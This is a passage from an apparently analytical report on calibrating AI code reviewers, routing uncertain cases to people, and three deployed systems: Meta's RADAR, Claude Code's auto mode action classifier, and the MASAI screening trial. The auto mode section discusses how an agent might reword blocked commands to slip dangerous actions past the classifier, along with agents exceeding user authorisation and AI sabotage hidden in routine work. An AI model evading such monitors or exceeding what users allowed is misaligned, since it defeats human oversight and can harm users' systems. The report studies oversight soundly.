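The mix of changes can also shift after the organisation has set the threshold. Suppose agents take on harder work and the share of defective changes rises from 5% to 20%, while the AI reviewer's error rates stay the same. The defective share of its approvals then rises from 1.2% to 5.3%, well above the 2% limit. If a better agent instead lowers the share of defective changes to 1%, changes with a recalibrated score of 20% would have only about a 5% chance of a defect, and people would read more of them than necessary.

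Jung and colleagues tested a milder shift by setting the threshold on answers from one group of chatbots and applying it to answers from another. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging for a routine change of agent, but both groups' answers came from the same collection of user conversations. Moving a coding agent from small bug fixes to database migrations could be a much bigger shift.

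Rewording the AI reviewer's task can matter as much as changing the agent. Dong had an auditor read the same scientific programs under two task descriptions, the first covering the whole research problem and the second focused on the one step the code was meant to carry out. Over eight readings, flags on correct programs fell from 68.7% under the first description to 36.0% under the second, and flags on defective ones fell from 87.7% to 72.8%. An organisation that edits its review prompt, or updates the agent or reviewer, should therefore check its threshold on newly labelled cases before relying on it again.

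### Errors that author and reviewer share

Two AI reviewers that each miss ten of the 50 defects will both miss only about two if their errors are independent, but they will miss the same ten if they have the same blind spots. The same applies to an agent that checks its own work before an AI reviewer does. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and reviewer from the same model family have nearly the same blind spots, because they share training data and design.

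Overlap is worst when a model reviews code in the same conversation where it wrote the code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write patches and rate their correctness. When the patch appeared in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response, AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because the model gave failing patches higher ratings. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

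The bias was much weaker for patches that another model had written. An AI reviewer can therefore do well on a fixed set of test patches and worse on its own output, so the labelled cases for recalibration should come from the agent it will review. The labels also need an independent source, such as people or thorough tests. If a similar model supplies them, patches with defects that both models miss will be labelled sound, and the reliability table will make the reviewer look more reliable than it is.

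Reviewing the output in a new conversation is an easy first step, and using a different model may help further. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A lightweight model from another company was no better than the original model.

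Dong's results show how easily a difference in strictness can look like a shared blind spot. A Claude model had written the short functions, and a stronger Claude model blocked only about 4% of the defective ones in eight readings, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra. But the stronger Claude model also blocked fewer correct functions, 3.3% compared with 16.0%. When Dong counted every concern, not just those the auditor rated as blocking, the stronger Claude model raised concerns about 59.1% of the defective functions and GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 34.5%, though the Claude model also objected to more correct ones. The Claude model had noticed many of the problems but had not rated them serious enough to block the code.

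Some defects escape every model because none has the necessary information. Dong found 57 defective functions that no auditor from any of three groups of models had flagged. For 44 of them, two AI raters judged that the specification didn't settle what the code should do. Those ratings were made after the experiment and may contain shared errors. If the ratings are right, a clearer specification would help more than another reviewer.

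A different kind of check may also help more than a different model. In another of Dong's tests, a program traced the numbers in scientific reports back to their source files. It flagged all 49 reports with inconsistent numbers but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared throughout. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

But feeding one check into the other can make their errors overlap again. Liu and Gao, whose AI auditors missed more vulnerabilities after reading false assurances from a static analyser, repeated the experiment with seven more models. False assurances again swayed verdicts more than false alarms did. Correct notes raised accuracy by only about two points in the models they tested for this. Two reviewers from different companies could therefore both approve a vulnerable change because they read the same wrong note.

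Telling the auditors to treat the analyser's assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared on new functions. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate call and then show the auditor which notes had failed. When false assurances were present, this raised one model's detection of vulnerable functions by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

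## Sending only uncertain cases to people

A reliable confidence score lets an organisation limit the share of defects among the changes it approves without human review. The riskier changes go to people, but the score doesn't show whether people will judge them better than the AI. An uncertain case may be as hard for a person as for the AI. If so, escalating it to a person instead of accepting the AI's verdict takes time without improving the decision.

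### When to escalate

Escalating a case improves accuracy only if the person is more likely than the AI to decide it correctly. Allowing for human time, the rule is to escalate if

(chance that the person is right) − (cost of the person's time ÷ loss from a wrong decision) > (chance that the AI is right)

The example of 1,000 changes shows how the rule works. If a change has a probability *x* of being defective, the AI does best to reject it when *x* is above 50% and approve it otherwise. It is then right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the larger of the two numbers. Suppose that a person finds 70% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes. For the four groups of changes in the previous section, using the observed share of defects in each, this gives:

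| Chance of a defect | AI is right | Person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| 2.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 57% | 57% | 81% |

On accuracy alone, people should decide the last two groups and leave the first two to the AI, because people are more likely to be right when the chance of a defect is above 6.7%. If a review takes 20 minutes and a wrong decision wastes ten hours, human review saves time only when the person is at least 3.3 percentage points more likely than the AI to be right. This raises the threshold to about 11%.

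This version of the rule treats rejecting a sound change and approving a defective one as equally bad. If missing a defect is far worse, a change with a 2.6% chance of a defect may still be worth sending to a person, even though the person would make more mistakes than the AI. The earlier break-even rule handles that case by counting only the loss from missed defects.

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to Chow in 1970. In Chow's version, declining has a fixed cost *c*, and the classifier should answer only if it is more than 1 − *c* sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two options and *c* = 0.2, so the classifier answers only if one option has a probability above 0.8. The rule needs accurate probabilities, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using it with inexact scores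 estimated from data.

A fixed cost of deferring doesn't account for who takes over the case or how good they are at it. Research on "learning to defer", which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues, replaces the fixed cost with the expected error of an actual person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that a system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Their framework can also add a cost for asking the person, and it reduces to Chow's rule if the total cost of deferring is constant.

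Under this rule, low AI confidence is not enough to justify escalation, because the person may do even worse. Escalation can still be justified when the AI is confident, since the person may have relevant information the AI lacks. For instance, a developer might know that a customer still depends on the function an agent just removed.

Mozannar and Sontag also recommend training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their illustration, an expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple classifier trained on all the cases does badly on both groups. If the training takes into account that the expert will handle the larger group, the classifier can be fitted to the smaller one. An organisation that buys a ready-made AI reviewer usually can't retrain it this way and can only choose when to defer.

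### Measuring how well people do

The rule requires an estimate of the person's accuracy on each kind of case. An organisation could have people review a random sample of changes and record how often they were right at each AI score. But those figures may not hold once routing starts, because people see a different mix of changes. In the example, defects make up 30% of the changes they review instead of 5%.

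The prevalence effect suggests that people will miss fewer defects when defects are more common. But *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports a user study in which participants tended to be less accurate on whichever kind of case made up most of what they received. If that holds for code, a reader who receives mostly defective changes will miss more of them. The paper calls its results inconclusive, so it would be unwise to assume an effect in either direction without measuring people under the routing they will work with.

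Whether to escalate a case also depends on the reviewer's workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose accuracy rises with practice and then falls with fatigue, so each escalation affects how well they handle later ones. The researchers tested this in a simulation, which can't show how quickly real reviewers tire. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts with a queue of escalated cases. When the queue is long, another escalation delays the cases behind it, so it makes sense to escalate less.

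### Advice on every case

In most experiments on people working with AI, the AI gives advice on every case and a person makes every decision, so cases aren't routed between them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

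Which of the two was better made a large difference. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which an AI with 73% accuracy helped with two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
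| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, AI advice helps people least on the tasks they are worst at. Routing is an attempt to find the cases within a single task where people are stronger than the AI, as they were with the birds, and leave the rest to the AI.

The 2024 analysis provides little evidence on whether routing works. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems it covered, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Those three showed a gain of 0.22 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

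*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update with newer, generative AI, found the same overall pattern. It used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but were 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, however. Combinations that divided the work between people and AI did better than those that didn't, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

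### Testing the rule on fact-checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the escalation rule directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at a larger prize. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers recalibrated its scores.

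The design depends on *V*(*x*), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it a probability *x* of being true. The AI alone is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). If accuracy is all that matters, people should decide the cases where *V*(*x*) is higher than that, and the AI should decide the rest.

A person who used all the information perfectly would never do worse than max(*x*, 1 − *x*), because they could always copy the AI. So if *V*(*x*) is lower than that, people are overruling the AI too often or in the wrong cases. If people made no such mistakes, automating decisions could save time but could not improve accuracy.

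In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But the similar averages hid large differences between confident and uncertain cases:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
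| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The most accurate policy was therefore to send cases in that range to people and let the AI decide the rest, where it was more confident.

The second stage took place in September 2024. Its 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The table also includes the AI alone for comparison. Times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

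| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People decide everything | Its probability | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide everything | One of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases | Nothing | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases | Its probability | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
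| AI decides everything | n/a | 73.3% | 0 |

The best routing policy was 2.6 points more accurate than showing people the AI's probability and letting them decide every case. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from 44.6 seconds to 20.1. The policy sent about 45% of statements to people, who still took roughly 44 seconds over each, so nearly all the saving came from statements they never saw.

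Routing was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, but it took about 33 minutes of human time per 100 statements, or about 21 minutes for each additional correct answer. The most uncertain cases were a much better use of that time. At an AI probability of 50%, people were 12 points more accurate than the AI. If each such statement takes 45 seconds, an additional correct answer takes about six minutes. Near 33% or 69%, people were barely more accurate than the AI. An organisation that values its reviewers' time should therefore escalate a narrower range of probabilities than the one that maximises accuracy.

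Showing people the AI's probability for the escalated statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The policy that showed it also used four more seconds per statement, partly because it sent slightly more statements to people. The probability helped when people decided every statement, because it distinguished statements that were probably true from those that were probably false. But the AI was unsure about all the escalated statements, so its exact probability gave people little useful information.

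The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, whatever policy produced it. This assumption seems close enough to true to be useful, since the first stage predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within 1.6 points. The clearest failure was that people who saw nothing from the AI did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that are easy for the AI are slightly easier for people too. If the same is true of code, people's average accuracy over all changes will be higher than their accuracy on the uncertain ones.

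The researchers also estimate in their appendix how far off the escalation rule can be if it ignores how people respond to routing. Suppose the AI accepts every statement it rates above 58% likely to be true, and people judge the rest without its help. When unaided people judged the full mix, they got 61.2% of those remaining statements right. But people who know that the remaining statements are less often true should be more willing to answer "false", and *V*(*x*) then predicts 65.3%. The researchers didn't run this policy, but the four-point difference is larger than the whole gain from routing.

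The results don't transfer directly to code review, where defects are rarer and missing one may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

### Less effort but too much confidence

Participants worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it was certain were true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. They still overruled some of its confident answers, and would have been right more often if they had copied them all.

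The two findings are compatible because people can search less and still put too much weight on the little they find. 29% of the statements that first-stage participants called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to their own evidence and to the AI's probability, with 1 as the correct weight for each. People gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's probability a weight of 0.8. Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, the AI's probability gives odds of 4 to 1 that a statement is true, and a quick search gives odds of 2.5 to 1 that it is false. The correct combined odds are 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6 to 1 in favour of true. With the weights people used, the odds are

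4^0.8 ÷ 2.5^1.6 ≈ 0.7

to 1, so the person answers "false".

In the researchers' fuller model, correcting all of people's errors in combining the evidence would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting their overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting their underuse of the AI's probability by only 0.1. The drop in effort made people's own evidence about 0.1 points less accurate overall, but 2.7 points less accurate on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

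Professional reviewers may distrust outside advice, which is a different problem from thinking too highly of their own judgment, as amateurs may. In an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and others, radiologists gave an estimated weight of 0.87 to their own evidence and 0.26 to the AI's. Routing can help with either problem because the AI's confident verdicts stand without anyone having to accept them.

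These findings don't necessarily conflict with the mammography experiments, in which readers followed wrong AI advice, because people can follow an AI too readily when it is wrong and still overrule it too often when it is right. Those experiments also included unusually many AI errors, whereas a well-calibrated AI is rarely wrong when it is confident. In addition, the fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement, which may have made them less inclined to follow the AI blindly.

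Exaggerating the AI's confidence probably wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers calculated that showing people more extreme probabilities would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people took them at face value. Once people learned to discount them, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, below the 73.5% for unexaggerated probabilities, because the exaggeration would hide useful differences between cases.

Asking people for their opinion first and combining it with the AI's by formula would also add little. A statistical model with access to both reached 75.3%, about the same as the 74.9% from routing.

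### With a stronger AI

GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated how a newer one would change the result. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with the *V*(*x*) they had measured in 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
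| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still review about one statement in seven, but they would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points before rounding. Most of these statements would be near the edges of the range, where people barely outperform the AI. At 45 seconds per statement, each additional correct answer would take roughly half an hour of human time. Having people decide every statement would be worse than leaving them out, because they would overrule too many of the AI's correct answers.

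No participants worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the estimate assumes that a person who sees a probability of 50% does equally well whichever model produced it. People may do worse with the newer model, and so add even less than estimated, because a statement that is still uncertain after the model's web search may be one that the web doesn't settle.

Errors in the answer key also make it hard to measure what people could add. The researchers checked 20 of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong on, and found that the official answer was incorrect or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that sample is representative, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%, which leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct.

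### Where routing has helped more

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows that people can improve the results of an AI that is more accurate than they are overall. The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. The researchers sent people only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

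That gain of 1.6 points is about 30 more correct verdicts. It took about 1,540 ratings, because an average of 5.5 people rated each sentence. Using one person per sentence would probably have been far more efficient. Individuals in a later round averaged 69.3% accuracy on the same sentences. At that accuracy, 280 ratings, one per sentence, would yield about 25 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, and the other 1,260 ratings would add only about five.

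Individuals did best when they were shown search results and quoted evidence without a verdict. This help also raised the accuracy of the majority vote on the 280 sentences to 84.5%, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

This helps explain why people gained so little from GPT-4o's probability in the other experiment. When an AI is unsure, its conclusion is unreliable, but the material it has collected may still save a person work. When an AI reviewer escalates a code change, it might help more by showing the relevant lines and test results than by arguing for a verdict.

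The 91.3% probably overstates what evidence alone achieved, because people from earlier rounds could take part again and had become more practised. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. In that round, evidence did not significantly improve accuracy, and the full AI output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. Routing uncertain cases to unaided people still reached 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to inflate the result.

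### Where routing has barely helped

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried a similar approach on a wider range of questions and found almost no gain. Jain also led this study, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups. The researchers collected 1,886 questions on expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. They dropped 300 from the routing test because the AI, GPT-5-mini, got nearly all right. They used 40% of the rest to set thresholds and tested routing on the other 952.

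The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

Those rules also used people's own confidence to decide whether to accept their answers. That may improve accuracy, but it wastes some of their work, because they have to answer a question before anyone knows whether to use the answer.

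The results of the three studies make more sense when the gain is split into two parts:

gain from routing = (share of cases sent to people) × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

| Study | Share sent to people | People's lead on uncertain cases | Gain from routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o | about 45% | about 3.5 points (calculated) | 1.6 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol (estimate) | 14% | about 3 points (calculated) | 0.4 points |
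| Jain and colleagues | 15% | 10.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 1–7% | −9.3 points on the least certain questions | 0.4 points |

People added four times as much to the AI in the DeepMind study as to GPT-5.6 Sol, because they were much better than the DeepMind study's AI on the cases it found uncertain. Overall accuracy doesn't explain the differences, since that AI was also more accurate on its task than GPT-5.6 Sol was on its own. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people did worse than the AI even on the 122 test questions where it was least confident, scoring 28.4% without help compared with the AI's 37.7%.

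Many of those questions were hard for anyone without specialist training. The participants were members of the public, and they got only 12.5% right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Experts might have done much better. This suggests that the value of escalating a code change depends heavily on who receives it. Escalation may improve on an uncertain AI's decision if the developer knows the codebase, but may only add delay if the developer has never seen it.

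Seeing the AI's two most likely answers with explanations raised people's accuracy on the least certain questions to 38.3%. But the improvement came mainly from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. On questions it had got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. This kind of help mostly brings people up to the AI's level of accuracy and does little to help them catch its errors.

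People could have improved accuracy more if the system had sent them the right questions. On 8.9% of questions the AI was wrong and people were right, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception-detection tests it was no better than chance. Yet people slightly outperformed the AI on one of those tests, 83.3% to 81.7%. In another, which involved sabotage by AI agents, people noticed signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations. If the AI is confident that nothing is wrong, a router that relies only on that confidence will not send people the sabotage they could recognise.

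## Three systems that let an AI clear routine cases

Three systems now route real work on a large scale, unlike the routing experiments, in which researchers knew the right answers and a wrong verdict harmed nobody. RADAR clears code changes at Meta, and auto mode clears Claude Code's actions. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, an AI score determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

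| | RADAR | Auto mode | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI sorts | Finished code changes | Actions an agent is about to take | Mammograms |
| What happens to a routine case | It joins the shared code, usually with no human review | It runs without a prompt | One radiologist reads it instead of two |
| Who receives a flagged case | A human reviewer | The agent, then the user after repeated blocks | Two radiologists |
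| Main evidence | Later problems, compared with those from other changes | Labelled actions and a sample of flagged sessions | A randomised trial that also counted missed cancers |

Only MASAI randomly assigned cases to routing or ordinary review, so its results are the easiest to interpret.

### How a change gets through RADAR

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR as a response to a backlog. Over a year, the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that got a review within 24 hours fell. RADAR handles a change in four steps:

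1. It checks whether the change is eligible. It excludes open-source code and code that falls under financial-reporting law, for example, and it applies different rules depending on where the change came from.
2. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident and ranks it against other changes. Only changes in the safest part of the ranking continue.
3. A language model reads the change. It must place every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a suspected bug or a large structural change, disqualifies the change.
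4. A change that passes every check can land, meaning that it joins the shared code. One that fails any check goes to a human reviewer.

The rules are strictest for changes that people write:

| Source of the change | What Meta vets beforehand | Default risk threshold | Does an AI read each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes the same edit everywhere | The program | None | No |
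| A bulk edit written by an AI model | The configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| A coding agent following a reusable prompt (a "runbook") | The runbook's record | Safest 50% if trusted, otherwise 20% | Yes |
| A person | The author's role and experience | Safest 5% | Yes |

A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected them. Meta also limits how many of the runbook's changes can land in a day. The runbook's record usefully supplements the AI's confidence because it shows how the same kind of change has turned out before. Adams and colleagues don't report whether the AI's confidence scores are calibrated.

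Changes from bots land after a delay, during which a reviewer can still reject them. An author whose change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards, and changes that pass a stricter set of checks don't need the later review. However, one part of Meta has loosened the risk threshold for bot changes so far that it relies on the AI review instead.

### Why so few of RADAR's changes cause incidents

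RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. Adams and colleagues report that developers reverted the changes RADAR landed one third as often as other changes, and that those changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

Much of that gap would probably exist no matter who did the reviewing, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause harm. The paper illustrates the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, flagged changes cause incidents at six times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times, a gap of more than 13 to 1 even if people review both groups equally well.

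RADAR is usually more selective than this. If the safest half of changes caused 2% of all incidents, its incident rate would be about one fiftieth of the other half's, even if the AI review contributed nothing. A group of mostly formatting fixes, new tests and deletions of unused code could plausibly be that safe. The score also mainly predicts incidents, and the gap is much wider for incidents than for reverts, as one would expect if the selection produced it.

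Another problem is that Meta calculated both rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. If every revert and incident came from the changes it landed, their revert rate would be about half that of other changes, and their incident rate about one thirtieth. The actual rates may lie between these and the reported ones, since some of the changes RADAR passed to people will have caused problems too.

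So the ratios don't show that RADAR finds defects as well as a human reviewer. To show that, Meta would have to compare RADAR with human reviewers on the same eligible changes. A footnote appears to report that experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is weak evidence, because experts who already know how an incident happened may find it hard to judge what a reviewer would have noticed.

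The ratios are better evidence that RADAR finds changes that need little attention, which may be all Meta wants from it. To apply the break-even rule, Meta would also need the actual incident rate, which the paper doesn't give. If one in 10,000 of the changes caused an incident, a 20-minute read that found 70% of defects would be worthwhile only if preventing an incident was worth more than about 4,800 hours of work. For most software it isn't worth that much, but preventing a serious outage at a company of Meta's size could be worth more.

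Meta also raised its risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say safety remained stable, but they give only the same ratios for the whole period, without separate rates for before and after the move.

A good overall ratio can hide a higher incident rate among the newly admitted changes. Suppose the safest quarter of changes causes 0.5% of all incidents and the next quarter causes 1.5%. Moving the threshold to include both quarters doubles the number of changes that can qualify but quadruples the incidents among them. The safest half still has about one fiftieth of the incident rate of the riskier half.

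A percentile also fixes the share of changes that can pass, but not the risk Meta accepts. If agents take on harder work and Meta updates the ranking to include it, the safest half of changes could be more dangerous than before.

The reported time saving is hard to interpret. According to the paper, RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%" compared with human review, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The reduction was 77% if human-reviewed changes took 330% longer (4.3 times as long), or 70% if they took 3.3 times as long. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time a change spent waiting for and undergoing review, which is at least possible as written. Selection also affects both figures, because people would probably have dealt with such simple changes faster than average.

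### How auto mode decides what to block

Auto mode judges single actions, so it decides much more often than RADAR and before the work is finished. To save time, it doesn't check everything. File reads and searches go ahead without a check because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them through version control. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a later comparison of approval systems for coding agents, describes the same exemption.

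Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project folder, go to an AI classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. This precaution is consistent with the evidence that false assurances mislead AI code auditors.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. The second reasons step by step, but only about actions the first blocked. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, and misses on 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

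| | Sound actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks and 11% of the correct ones. Suppose ten in 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about nine of them along with 849 sound actions, so only 1% of its blocks would be correct. Both stages together would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 sound ones, so 17% of the blocks would be correct.

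Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm a false block does, which in auto mode is usually one retry by the agent. If each retry took a minute, 800 of them would take about 13 hours, so the second stage would be worthwhile only if the average extra miss did less damage than losing those 13 hours. Deleting a stale branch would do less, but deleting a production database would do far more.

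The miss rate is also uncertain. The classifier missed about nine of 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Actions that people overlook may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher miss rate of 81% in a stress test of deliberately ambiguous requests, a much harder mix than ordinary work.

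Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after the changes, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% can't replace the earlier 17% figure.

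### When the agent receives the flag

If auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the process ends.

People therefore see few false alarms and have little chance to tire of them. This depends on the second stage. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 sound actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

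But an agent that keeps trying can get a dangerous action through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. That figure is probably too high, because most agents will follow the instruction and the classifier is likely to judge similar attempts similarly. Still, an agent that rewords a blocked command gives it another chance to pass.

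A person also never sees the dangerous actions that the classifier allows, because the limit of three or 20 blocks only catches an agent that the classifier stops repeatedly.

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These users had real work at stake, unlike the 1,053 paid testers who missed most of the dangerous commands.

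However, the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, so the percentages don't measure the overall risk of either mode. Suppose the system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. Applying the two percentages gives about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall, despite its much lower percentage of harmful sessions among those flagged. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

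The users also chose their own mode and had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. They may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse. They may also give auto mode longer tasks with more opportunities for harm, which would have the opposite effect. The AI grader could also have made mistakes. The result is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison of all sessions would be.

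By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### A randomised test in breast screening

Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could identify the women who needed only one reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,915 women who were randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading.

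The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist, instead of the usual two, read those that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total, and any that the software failed to process. Unlike RADAR and auto mode, the system therefore never cleared a case by itself.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
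| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The trial counted readings, not minutes, so the time saved may differ from 44.2%.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, because screening can find more cancers and still miss others. The final results appeared in the Lancet in January 2026, and *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises them. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers in the two groups.

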